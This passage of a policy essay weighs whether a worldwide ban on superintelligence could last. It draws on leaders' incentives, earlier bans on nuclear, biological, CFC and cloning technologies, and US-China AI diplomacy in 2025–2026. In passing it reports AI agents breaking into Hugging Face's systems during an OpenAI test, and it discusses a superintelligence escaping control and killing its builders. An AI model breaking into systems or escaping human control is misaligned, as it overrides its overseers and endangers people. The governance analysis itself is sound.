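A secure dictator who sees a one-in-five chance of such a coup by the project's managers would not build superintelligence at any level of danger above zero. Fear of the managers could therefore deter even a ruler who dismisses every warning about extinction. It would deter an insecure ruler much less, since he would still build at a danger of 60%.

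The insecure rulers in this model are the most tempted to build superintelligence, but they usually run countries that can't yet do it. To build it in the near future, a government needs a large supply of chips, skilled researchers and years of political stability. China is much more likely to have these than a regime expecting a coup next year. Falling computing costs would weaken this protection by making it possible for less stable governments to build superintelligence.

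### Elected leaders and the treaties they inherit

Elected leaders have weaker personal reasons to gamble, because most can retire safely. They may also have less reason to make sacrifices for a ban. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, leaders with the largest coalitions stayed in office for 3.1 years on average, compared with 5.2 years for those with the smallest. A president who enforces a ban will face angry investors and perhaps slower growth within that time, but voters may never be sure that the ban prevented a catastrophe.

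Lobbying makes this worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use defense spending to show that even a public good creates private profits, such as those of defense contractors. AI companies and chip makers would lose a great deal from a ban, so they have a strong reason to fight it. The benefit to any one voter is harder to see, and few voters will devote themselves to campaigning for one.

Democracies also leave treaties, and they can do so without a coup or a hidden breach. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol after a change of government. A ban that visibly costs money would be an obvious target for an opposition candidate who thought the danger was exaggerated.

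Way and Weeks, however, cite research by Miller and Sagan, who argue that democracies that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty keep their commitments longer than other states. Legislatures can also make it harder to leave a treaty. Since 2023, US law has forbidden a president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could protect an AI treaty in the same way, although no court has tested the NATO law and a later Congress could repeal it.

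A dictator may keep a promise for longer by staying in power, but when a personalist ruler dies, the country may have no party or court strong enough to hold the successor to it. Formal term limits don't always determine when a leader leaves, either. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite a finding that over a quarter of leaders subject to them stay beyond their term.

A democracy can also have a leader who wants superintelligence for personal power. Forethought gives the example of a popular president who demands that AI systems across the government put presidential instructions first. Democracies rarely have military coups, partly because soldiers expect one another to refuse to take part. If machines replaced enough soldiers, an elected leader could face the same temptation as a dictator and stand to gain much more than another term.

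### Small states and what they want in return

As computing gets cheaper, a ban will depend on more governments complying. If two governments each had an independent 1% chance of breaking the ban every year, there would be an 18% chance of at least one breach in ten years. With ten such governments, the chance would be 63%.

Small and isolated regimes could have a strong motive to seek superintelligence. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* argues that nuclear weapons are losing importance for rich military powers but may be becoming more attractive to countries without advanced forces. A weak state might similarly see superintelligence as its only way to catch up. But wanting superintelligence would not guarantee getting it. Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* notes that some dictators who sought the bomb came close while others "failed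 spectacularly". Its cases are Iraq and Libya, where the leader dominated decisions at the expense of state institutions.

Sanctions have an uncertain effect on personalist regimes. The ruler can let the population bear the hardship and blame foreigners for it. North Korea, for instance, was spending an estimated 2% of its economic output on nuclear weapons alone. But Way and Weeks also cite Escribà-Folch and Wright, who found that sanctions destabilize personalist rulers more than party or military regimes, perhaps because personalist rulers rely on foreign income to pay their supporters. Way and Weeks caution that the comparison may be misleading, since other autocrats may risk sanctions only when they have firm support at home.

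Offers of trade and recognition have sometimes persuaded rulers to give up weapons programs. Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003, and Western governments lifted sanctions and restored relations. Eight years later, rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi and killed him. The Wilson Center cites Gaddafi and a second dictator who lost power and their lives after ending their nuclear programs, and warns that other autocrats now have a personal interest in keeping their nuclear ambitions. The uprising in Libya had its own causes, but a dictator deciding whether to disarm may still fear the same outcome.

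Ukraine received written security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia in 1994 when it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. South Korea fared better after it abandoned a nuclear weapons program in the 1970s under heavy American pressure, and American troops remained there to defend it. The difference suggests that a guarantee is worth much more when the guarantor has forces in place and a lasting interest in using them.

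Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement shows how a side payment can fail because the payer changes its mind. Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 under a new president and restored the sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

A state that joined an AI ban early would have an easier choice than these countries, because it would be giving up something it had not built. It could also benefit immediately, for example from the supervised access to chips that the MIRI draft offers. If it later had to hand over chips it already owned, it would want protection that did not depend on the result of one American election or on one Chinese leader. A joint guarantee from the United States and China would be more valuable than a promise from either, but only while they remained willing to enforce it against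 each other.

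## What happened to earlier bans on dangerous technology

Governments have tried to ban or restrict several dangerous technologies over the past eighty years, with mixed results. These cases show what leaders did when they had a real choice, which a payoff model cannot show. The most useful cases are those where the banned technology became cheaper or a powerful government badly wanted it, because a ban on superintelligence would have to hold under both conditions.

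### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the offer to a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers prepared for the State Department. The advisers thought inspections alone could not stop a country from cheating. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. The authority would spread the plants across several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

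The original plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations, made it much harsher by adding swift penalties for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and removing the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, requiring every country to destroy its bombs within three months, and left each government to punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively killed it.

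Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that the plan faced more than enough obstacles to make it fail. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted to keep the American bomb because they doubted that their shrinking army could defend Europe without it. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet program.

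American officials also overestimated how hard it would be for the Soviet Union to catch up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium. Two science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. A government that overestimates its lead in AI will see little reason to trade that lead for a ban.

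The United States did not use force to protect its monopoly on atomic bombs, either. Several generals wanted to attack the Soviet program before it succeeded, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war, but the American public was tired of fighting. The MIRI draft relies on force as a last resort. If the only country with atomic bombs would not attack a rival's program, it is hard to be confident that one nuclear power would attack another's data centers.

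Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. They think its success would have required something like Stalin dying in 1945 or the two superpowers being equally strong. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Still, the radical plan became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes periods like this as brief windows in which ambitious proposals become politically possible, though most of the proposals fail.

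The same review reports the argument that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. China could raise this objection to a ban that began while American companies were ahead. The objection is weaker than it was in 1946, because a ban on superintelligence would leave neither country with the forbidden system.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Four countries had nuclear weapons in March 1963. Kennedy feared that there might be ten by 1970, and that a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25" countries with them (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). More than sixty years later there are nine, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

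The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, gets some of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. It allows five countries to have them. All other members agree to inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will work toward disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, which makes it one of the closest precedents for a permanent ban, although any member can still leave with three months' notice.

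It is hard to know how much the treaty itself achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his numbers were more a warning of what might happen without one than a forecast. Many countries also had American protection or concluded that a bomb was not worth building. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) reports that governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them.

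Of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons programs, South Africa had gone furthest. It secretly built six bombs, dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed the program in 1993. By then the Cold War was over and Cuban troops had left Angola, so the government had lost its main reason for wanting the bombs. It was also preparing to give up white minority rule. South Africa could reverse its decision because the bombs did nothing in storage, but a government that built an uncontrollable superintelligence might not be able to.

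Nuclear weapons are another case of a forbidden technology getting cheaper. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, and engineers usually raise that share to about 90%. The main early American method, gaseous diffusion, took enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. Modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth as much electricity.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and enough uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 of them. Diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit and a modern centrifuge about 50. Spread over a year, the power needed for one bomb is:

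- **Diffusion:** 5,000 × 2,500 / 8,760 hours ≈ 1,400 kilowatts
- **Centrifuges:** 5,000 × 50 / 8,760 hours ≈ 29 kilowatts

The second figure is about the power use of thirty homes. Inspectors therefore lost one of their best clues to a secret enrichment plant. Inspectors enforcing a ban on superintelligence would similarly lose the giant data center as a clue if AI training became cheap enough.

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch company, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan and used them in its bomb program. His network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Western governments broke it up only after they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in 2003.

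Yet cheaper enrichment did not produce dozens of nuclear states. Centrifuges are difficult to make because they spin extremely fast, and export controls cover many of the parts. Libya bought the equipment but never got an enrichment plant working. This is encouraging for a ban, because it shows that a project can remain difficult even as its cost falls. But a stolen AI model would be much more useful than a stolen centrifuge design, because the model would already be built.

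North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, violated it while still a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

Iran might try to build a bomb too. The United States and Israel began massive strikes on the country in late February 2026. A preliminary deal to end the war followed in June, but the UN's nuclear chief warned that Iran's promise not to build a bomb would need very strong verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). In September, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

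Later that month Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the treaty, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) that in November they were still debating an exit. The outcome is still unknown after two rounds of bombing in two years, and the bombing has given Iranian supporters of a bomb a new argument.

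### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then secretly expanded its bioweapons program, hiding much of the work inside a supposedly civilian organization, Biopreparat. At its height the program employed tens of thousands of people.

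In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they didn't get a detailed inside account of the Soviet biological weapons program until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

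This is evidence against relying on whistleblowers to expose a government's secret AI project. Suppose 30,000 people worked in the Soviet program for fifteen years, and it had an even chance of staying secret that long. Each person's chance of exposing it would then have been about one in 650,000 per year. Many of the staff probably knew little about the program as a whole, and Soviet citizens could not easily leave the country. A modern dictatorship could recreate both conditions.

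The Soviet motive for breaking the ban is also discouraging. The country already had thousands of nuclear warheads and hardly needed biological weapons. The United States had ended its own biological weapons program in 1969, but some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In the payoff model, this amounts to putting the chance of an American breach close to 100%, although the United States had not breached the ban.

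Aguirre counts advanced biological weapons as a case of restraint. Most countries did show restraint, but the Soviet Union kept developing these weapons for well over a decade after the ban. The example is evidence that most governments will comply with a ban, but a ban on superintelligence needs all of them to comply.

Breaking this ban has also become much cheaper. Making one letter of a gene to order cost roughly $10 around 2000 and under 10 cents by the late 2010s. In 2017 news broke that a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to harm people, from DNA bought by mail. The project took about six months and cost around $100,000. The virus has about 212,000 letters, so at the price around 2000 the DNA alone would have cost about $2 million.

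A hundredfold fall over eighteen years is about 1.3-fold a year. At the threefold yearly rate for AI training, the fall over the same period would be almost 400 million-fold. The ban in biology has therefore faced a much slower fall in costs than a ban on AI would. It has held up partly because few people want to start a pandemic. Many, but not all, companies that make DNA also check orders for dangerous sequences.

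### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful ban on a widely used technology. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has stopped making about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

Any country with a chemical industry could have broken the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs, but few had much reason to. Companies developed substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support controls. Rich countries paid much of poorer countries' cost of complying. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. As the substitutes improved, complying became cheaper and cheating less profitable.

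Some people still violated the ban on CFCs. Smugglers were selling them in the United States by the mid-1990s. After 2012, the atmosphere contained more CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, than scientists expected, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after they published the finding in 2018. The ozone layer could withstand a few years of violations, and scientists could detect them by measuring the air.

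Narrow AI might replace superintelligence the way substitutes replaced CFCs, as Aguirre hopes, but the comparison fails for military power. A country that settles for narrow AI could lose a great deal if its neighbor builds a superintelligence and controls it, while giving up CFCs carried no such military risk.

Drafters of an AI treaty could borrow the Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening its limits. If the members cannot reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for everyone without ratification, as long as it includes most of the richer members and most of the poorer ones. Members have used this procedure several times as substitutes improved and scientists learned more. The MIRI draft would instead require the United States and China to agree before a tighter limit could last more than thirty days. The limits in an AI ban would have to fall much faster than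 the limits on CFCs did.

### Human cloning and edited babies

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone since, although Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018. The UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration on human cloning in 2005 over the objections of many members, but there is no binding worldwide treaty. Restraint depends on national laws and on near-universal disapproval among scientists.

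Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, considers human genetic modification a notable example of restraint. Countries barely pursue it, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. However, an edited or cloned baby would be of no use to a government for at least twenty years, and most leaders will have left office by then. A superintelligence could give a government an advantage within months.

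The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which scientists first used in human cells around 2013, made this restraint much easier to break. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The punishment probably discouraged others, and it is a good sign that China imposed it on its own citizen, but it came after the births. Disapproval had stopped all but one of the world's qualified laboratories. With gene editing, the damage from that failure was limited to a few children, so society could respond and the taboo could recover.

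### Technologies that people left alone

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes three case studies of restraint. The first is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, which might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. The second is nuclear power, which several countries have banned or made very expensive. The third is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines to the public more than a month sooner.

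Nuclear power is especially relevant to the cost of breaking a ban because it provides evidence that restrictions can interrupt a technology's fall in cost. At first, new plants got cheaper as companies built more of them, as Wright's rule predicts. Around 1970, regulation and public opposition began to slow construction, so the industry had fewer chances to learn. AI Impacts is very uncertain whether AI would follow the same pattern, because developers might be able to make dangerous progress without selling much to the public.

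Grace argues that economic forces are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. The example shows that valuable inventions can wait a long time when few people are pursuing them. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which several of the world's richest companies are trying to build.

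Maas has collected the largest set of cases. They include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Maas puts the number of candidate cases at about 160, many of which still need analysis.

Such a collection cannot show how often restraint works, because nobody has listed the technologies that were just as dangerous and tempting but that people built anyway. Restraint would have succeeded half the time if there were 160 of those, and 9% of the time if there were 1,600.

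Maas fairly counters that historians overlook many cases of restraint, because weapons that were built are better remembered than plans that were abandoned. But some of the cases on the list may not be restraint. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early 1900s partly because buyers saw gasoline cars as more masculine, but weak batteries seem at least as good an explanation. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas acknowledges that governments often dropped a technology because it looked too expensive or unworkable, or because of political infighting. Treaties, public pressure or concern about risk seem to have been decisive in only a few cases.

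How researchers choose cases also affects how well those cases apply to superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which people gave up a valuable technology because of harms that would not directly affect them. A superintelligence that escaped control would kill its builders along with everyone else, so a leader who believed in the danger would have a stronger reason to hold back than anyone in those cases. But AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to doubt its case studies to be that it is often unclear who would have profited from the technologies, whereas the profits from a controllable superintelligence would go first to whoever built it.

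AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and several kinds of weapons as plausible cases, but AI Impacts has not investigated them. The detailed evidence therefore comes from three technologies, none of which could let a country dominate its rivals.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A ban on superintelligence could be easier to keep than a ban on nuclear weapons, because a nuclear bomb does not act against its owner and nobody has a use for a system that kills its maker. Grace compares such a system to a worthless machine that nobody bothers to build. Biological weapons partly share this danger, since a contagious germ can spread back to the country that released it. The Soviet Union developed them anyway, presumably because its leaders thought they could manage the risk. Leaders might make the same mistake about superintelligence.

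More nuclear weapons also add little to a country's security once it can strike back after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops adding to a country's power. They also note that nuclear technology began in government hands, while private companies develop most AI and will keep advancing it. The world had already seen what an atomic bomb did to a city when the negotiations began.

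The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has a more modest aim than a ban on superintelligence. It began with five nuclear powers and is meant to keep the number low. It also forbids something physicists can define. Nobody knows how much progress would produce a superintelligence, so Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues also has to forbid activities that "materially advance toward" one.

The largest difference is that building superintelligence even once might be irreversible. The table shows how soon each restriction would have failed if a single breach by anyone in the world had counted as failure.

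| Restriction | Starting point | First known failure | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | In force in 1970 | India, which never joined, tests a nuclear device in 1974 | 4 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | In force in 1975 | Secret Soviet program already running | 0 |
| Montreal Protocol | In force in 1989 | CFC smuggling by the mid-1990s | About 6 |
| Taboo on editing babies | CRISPR works in human cells, 2013 | He Jiankui, 2018 | 5 |
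| Taboo on human cloning | Dolly announced in 1997 | None confirmed | 29 so far |

This is a harsh test, because none of these restrictions had to be perfect or was designed to be. Governments would surely work harder to stop a technology that could end humanity after one mistake. But only the taboo on human cloning passes the test, and governments have had little reason to break it.

Even if a ban went fifty years without a breach, its yearly risk of a breach could still be as high as 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A ban has an even chance of lasting a century if that risk is 0.7%. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 0.7% would take about 430 years without a breach, far longer than any modern arms treaty has existed.

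### Two readings of the same record

An optimist can point out that people have repeatedly thought a danger was inevitable when it wasn't. The world has nine nuclear powers instead of the 25 once feared, although knowledge of how to build a bomb spread and enrichment became far cheaper. Most governments that considered building a bomb gave up the idea. Countries replaced CFCs within a few decades, and scientists have refrained from cloning humans even without a binding global treaty. Most of these efforts also continued after their first failure and became stricter.

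A pessimist might argue that restraint worked best where governments had substitutes or little to gain. When the technology promised military power, the Soviet Union refused one ban and cheated on another, while India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI Impacts, which is fairly hopeful about restraint, warns that even the control achieved over nuclear power would not be enough if a single AI system could endanger the whole world.

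The history of nuclear weapons gives a rough estimate of how long a ban might last. Since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built nuclear weapons, an average of one country every fourteen years, or about 7% a year. At that rate, a ban that fails if any country breaks it would have about a 12% chance of lasting thirty years. A count more favorable to bans includes only North Korea, the one country that built a bomb after joining the treaty. One failure in 56 years is about 1.8% a year, which gives a ban a 58% chance of lasting thirty years and a 17% chance of lasting a century.

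The generous count is reasonable only if every capable country joins or the members can stop outsiders, and they failed to stop India and Pakistan. Even then, the record supports a halt of a few decades much better than it supports a permanent ban. Neither rate would stay constant for superintelligence. The risk would probably start lower, because nobody knows how to build it yet, and then grow as computing and algorithms improved.

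## What governments said and did in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders have to infer how today's leaders weigh the danger of superintelligence from their words and actions, which gave conflicting evidence in 2026. The American and Chinese presidents met three times and agreed to keep talking about AI risks, but they announced no limits on either country's most powerful systems. Meanwhile, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to chips, and China worked on replacing American chips.

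### Where the two governments stood in 2025

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned against "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, which China and India signed. That July the White House published an AI Action Plan that describes a race for global dominance. In September its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

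China's government presented itself as a supporter of international rules. Days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. A month later, China's cabinet set a target of more than 90% adoption for AI devices and agents by 2030. International rules conflict with this expansion only if they forbid building some kinds of AI.

Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to reach an international agreement on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, the closest the American and Chinese leaders have come to such an agreement is a loosely described understanding about military AI.

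### The United Nations in September 2026

AI dominated the opening week of the UN General Assembly, two months after AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI test. Aguirre (2026) outlines the week in *Statement*. On Monday, September 21, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. On Tuesday, António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his last address to world leaders as UN secretary-general, and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology.

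On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. A company could support all three and keep building more powerful systems. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, thought the week's appeals fell short. He wanted every country to license AI companies and halt work on recursive self-improvement.

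The declaration probably matters more as a sign of worry than as a step toward a ban. Twenty-two countries are about a ninth of the UN's members, and a country with no prospect of building superintelligence gives up little by declaring that AI must stay under control.

Finland's own conduct shows that a government can want both controls on the technology and a share of it. In April, according to the AI Governance Tracker, Finland and Canada agreed to expand their AI computing capacity and explore joint work on frontier models, with safety as a design principle. In an August memo, researchers at Uppsala University (2026) argue that a mid-sized economy that adopts foreign AI will depend on whoever controls it, while one that limits adoption may fall irreversibly behind. They propose that such countries pool their chips, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models of their own.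 This is not any government's policy, but if governments adopted it, a ban would need the consent of one more group building frontier models.

Trump's rejection that week repeated the position Kratsios had taken at the UN a year earlier.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi held their first summit of 2026 in Beijing from May 13 to 15. A centre at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collected specialists' views on the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue. The sceptics had more evidence for their view, as the leaders' talks on AI guardrails ended with nothing signed, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

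Trust was also low. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo, from around the time of the summit, in which Kratsios alleged that Chinese groups were running "industrial-scale" operations to steal American companies' most advanced AI. If that is right, an American decision to build would also help China get the same system sooner, because stealing a finished model is far cheaper than training one. An American president who believed the memo would have a reason to build less, or at least to guard the results much better. The White House chose something like the second option and kept arguing for speed.

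The leaders met again in Washington in late September. On September 24, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted Trump as saying he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The same day, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue and were discussing guardrails privately.

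The private talks were the better guide to the result. Two days later the governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House added that the next round of a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits would take place by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

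An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, though it wouldn't limit AI development. If a Chinese training run failed because of a software fault and Beijing suspected American sabotage, officials who could reach each other within minutes would have a much better chance of clearing up the misunderstanding than officials who had to go through embassies. MIRI's plan for reaching a full agreement includes secure lines between officials as an early step, well before any limit on training. The September deal is consistent with that plan, but equally consistent with two governments that intend to race and want to avoid an accidental war.

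### What "super intelligence" means to Trump

The White House calls the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for AI in general, and the White House says the Chinese side agreed to use the term as well. Despite its name, the forum is not a negotiation about machines smarter than humanity.

The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) advertises a Fox News interview in which Trump talks about super intelligence, but he uses the term for today's chatbots as well as anything more powerful. This makes the official record easy to misread. A leader who promised to manage the risks of "SI" would not have promised anything specific about superintelligence, and a ban on "SI" in Trump's sense would outlaw products that hundreds of millions of people use. Treaty drafters would have to separate Trump's meaning from the narrower one, and then define the narrower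 one, which is harder.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time on November 19 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Their hour-long meeting was friendly, but Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved. One consultant at the summit thought both governments might prefer to start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust.

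A day later, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made the largest claim about AI. He said in an interview that the US and China had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Biden and Xi had reached an understanding in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding covers far more.

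But the understanding is also much vaguer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how it would work. An officer who approves a thousand targets an hour on a machine's advice is "involved" in some sense. A rule about who may order an attack also doesn't limit how powerful the advising machine can become, so both governments could keep this promise and still build superintelligence.

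The Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention the military agreement. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent in AsiaOne | Not mentioned in Xiong |
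| Human control of AI in general | Bessent speaks only of military use | Xi calls for it |
| Guardrails | Trump says that both leaders think them good | Not mentioned |
| Cooperation on AI | Bessent stresses keeping the American lead | Trump asks for more of it |
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" when Xi speaks, "super intelligence" when Trump does |

Official accounts of the same meeting normally differ, since each government reports what suits it, and Xi's general wording would also cover military AI. China's silence therefore doesn't show that Bessent invented the agreement. But only the American side has described it, so the United States would have a poor basis for holding China to it later.

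Some headlines announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The claim rests on an interview Trump gave to NBC. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but acknowledged that the two leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, in The Korea Times, 2026) more cautiously reports Trump as saying that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good. The two leaders therefore seem to have favored guardrails without choosing any specific ones.

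Trump had sounded quite different in a speech to the APEC leaders the same day. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and then promised to oppose "any form of robust regulation". In Turkish, Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust".

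The one-word difference between the two versions of the speech could matter. Someone who opposes "globalist" regulation might still accept national rules or a deal between two presidents, while someone who opposes "robust" regulation would reject a ban in any form. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also describes Trump as rejecting global rules. But in both versions, Trump goes on to promise to block anything that would control or stifle the technology, which would include a ban on superintelligence.

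Later that day Trump and Xi joined Vladimir Putin for a three-way "peace declaration". It covered UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, but not AI (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. China still refuses three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. A government that is behind in AI could use the same argument against a freeze, and in the models of AI races the weaker state needs more persuading.

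Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies. Trade is their main unfinished business. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the G20's agenda, so other countries will have little chance to put AI on it. Republicans lost control of both houses of Congress in November, so AI legislation, including the Sanders and Casar bill, has a somewhat better chance in the new Congress, although Trump could veto it.

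### Chips and money

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes this as a move to limit the remote access that several countries can offer. The rules close a gap, since a company can train a model on rented chips without importing any.

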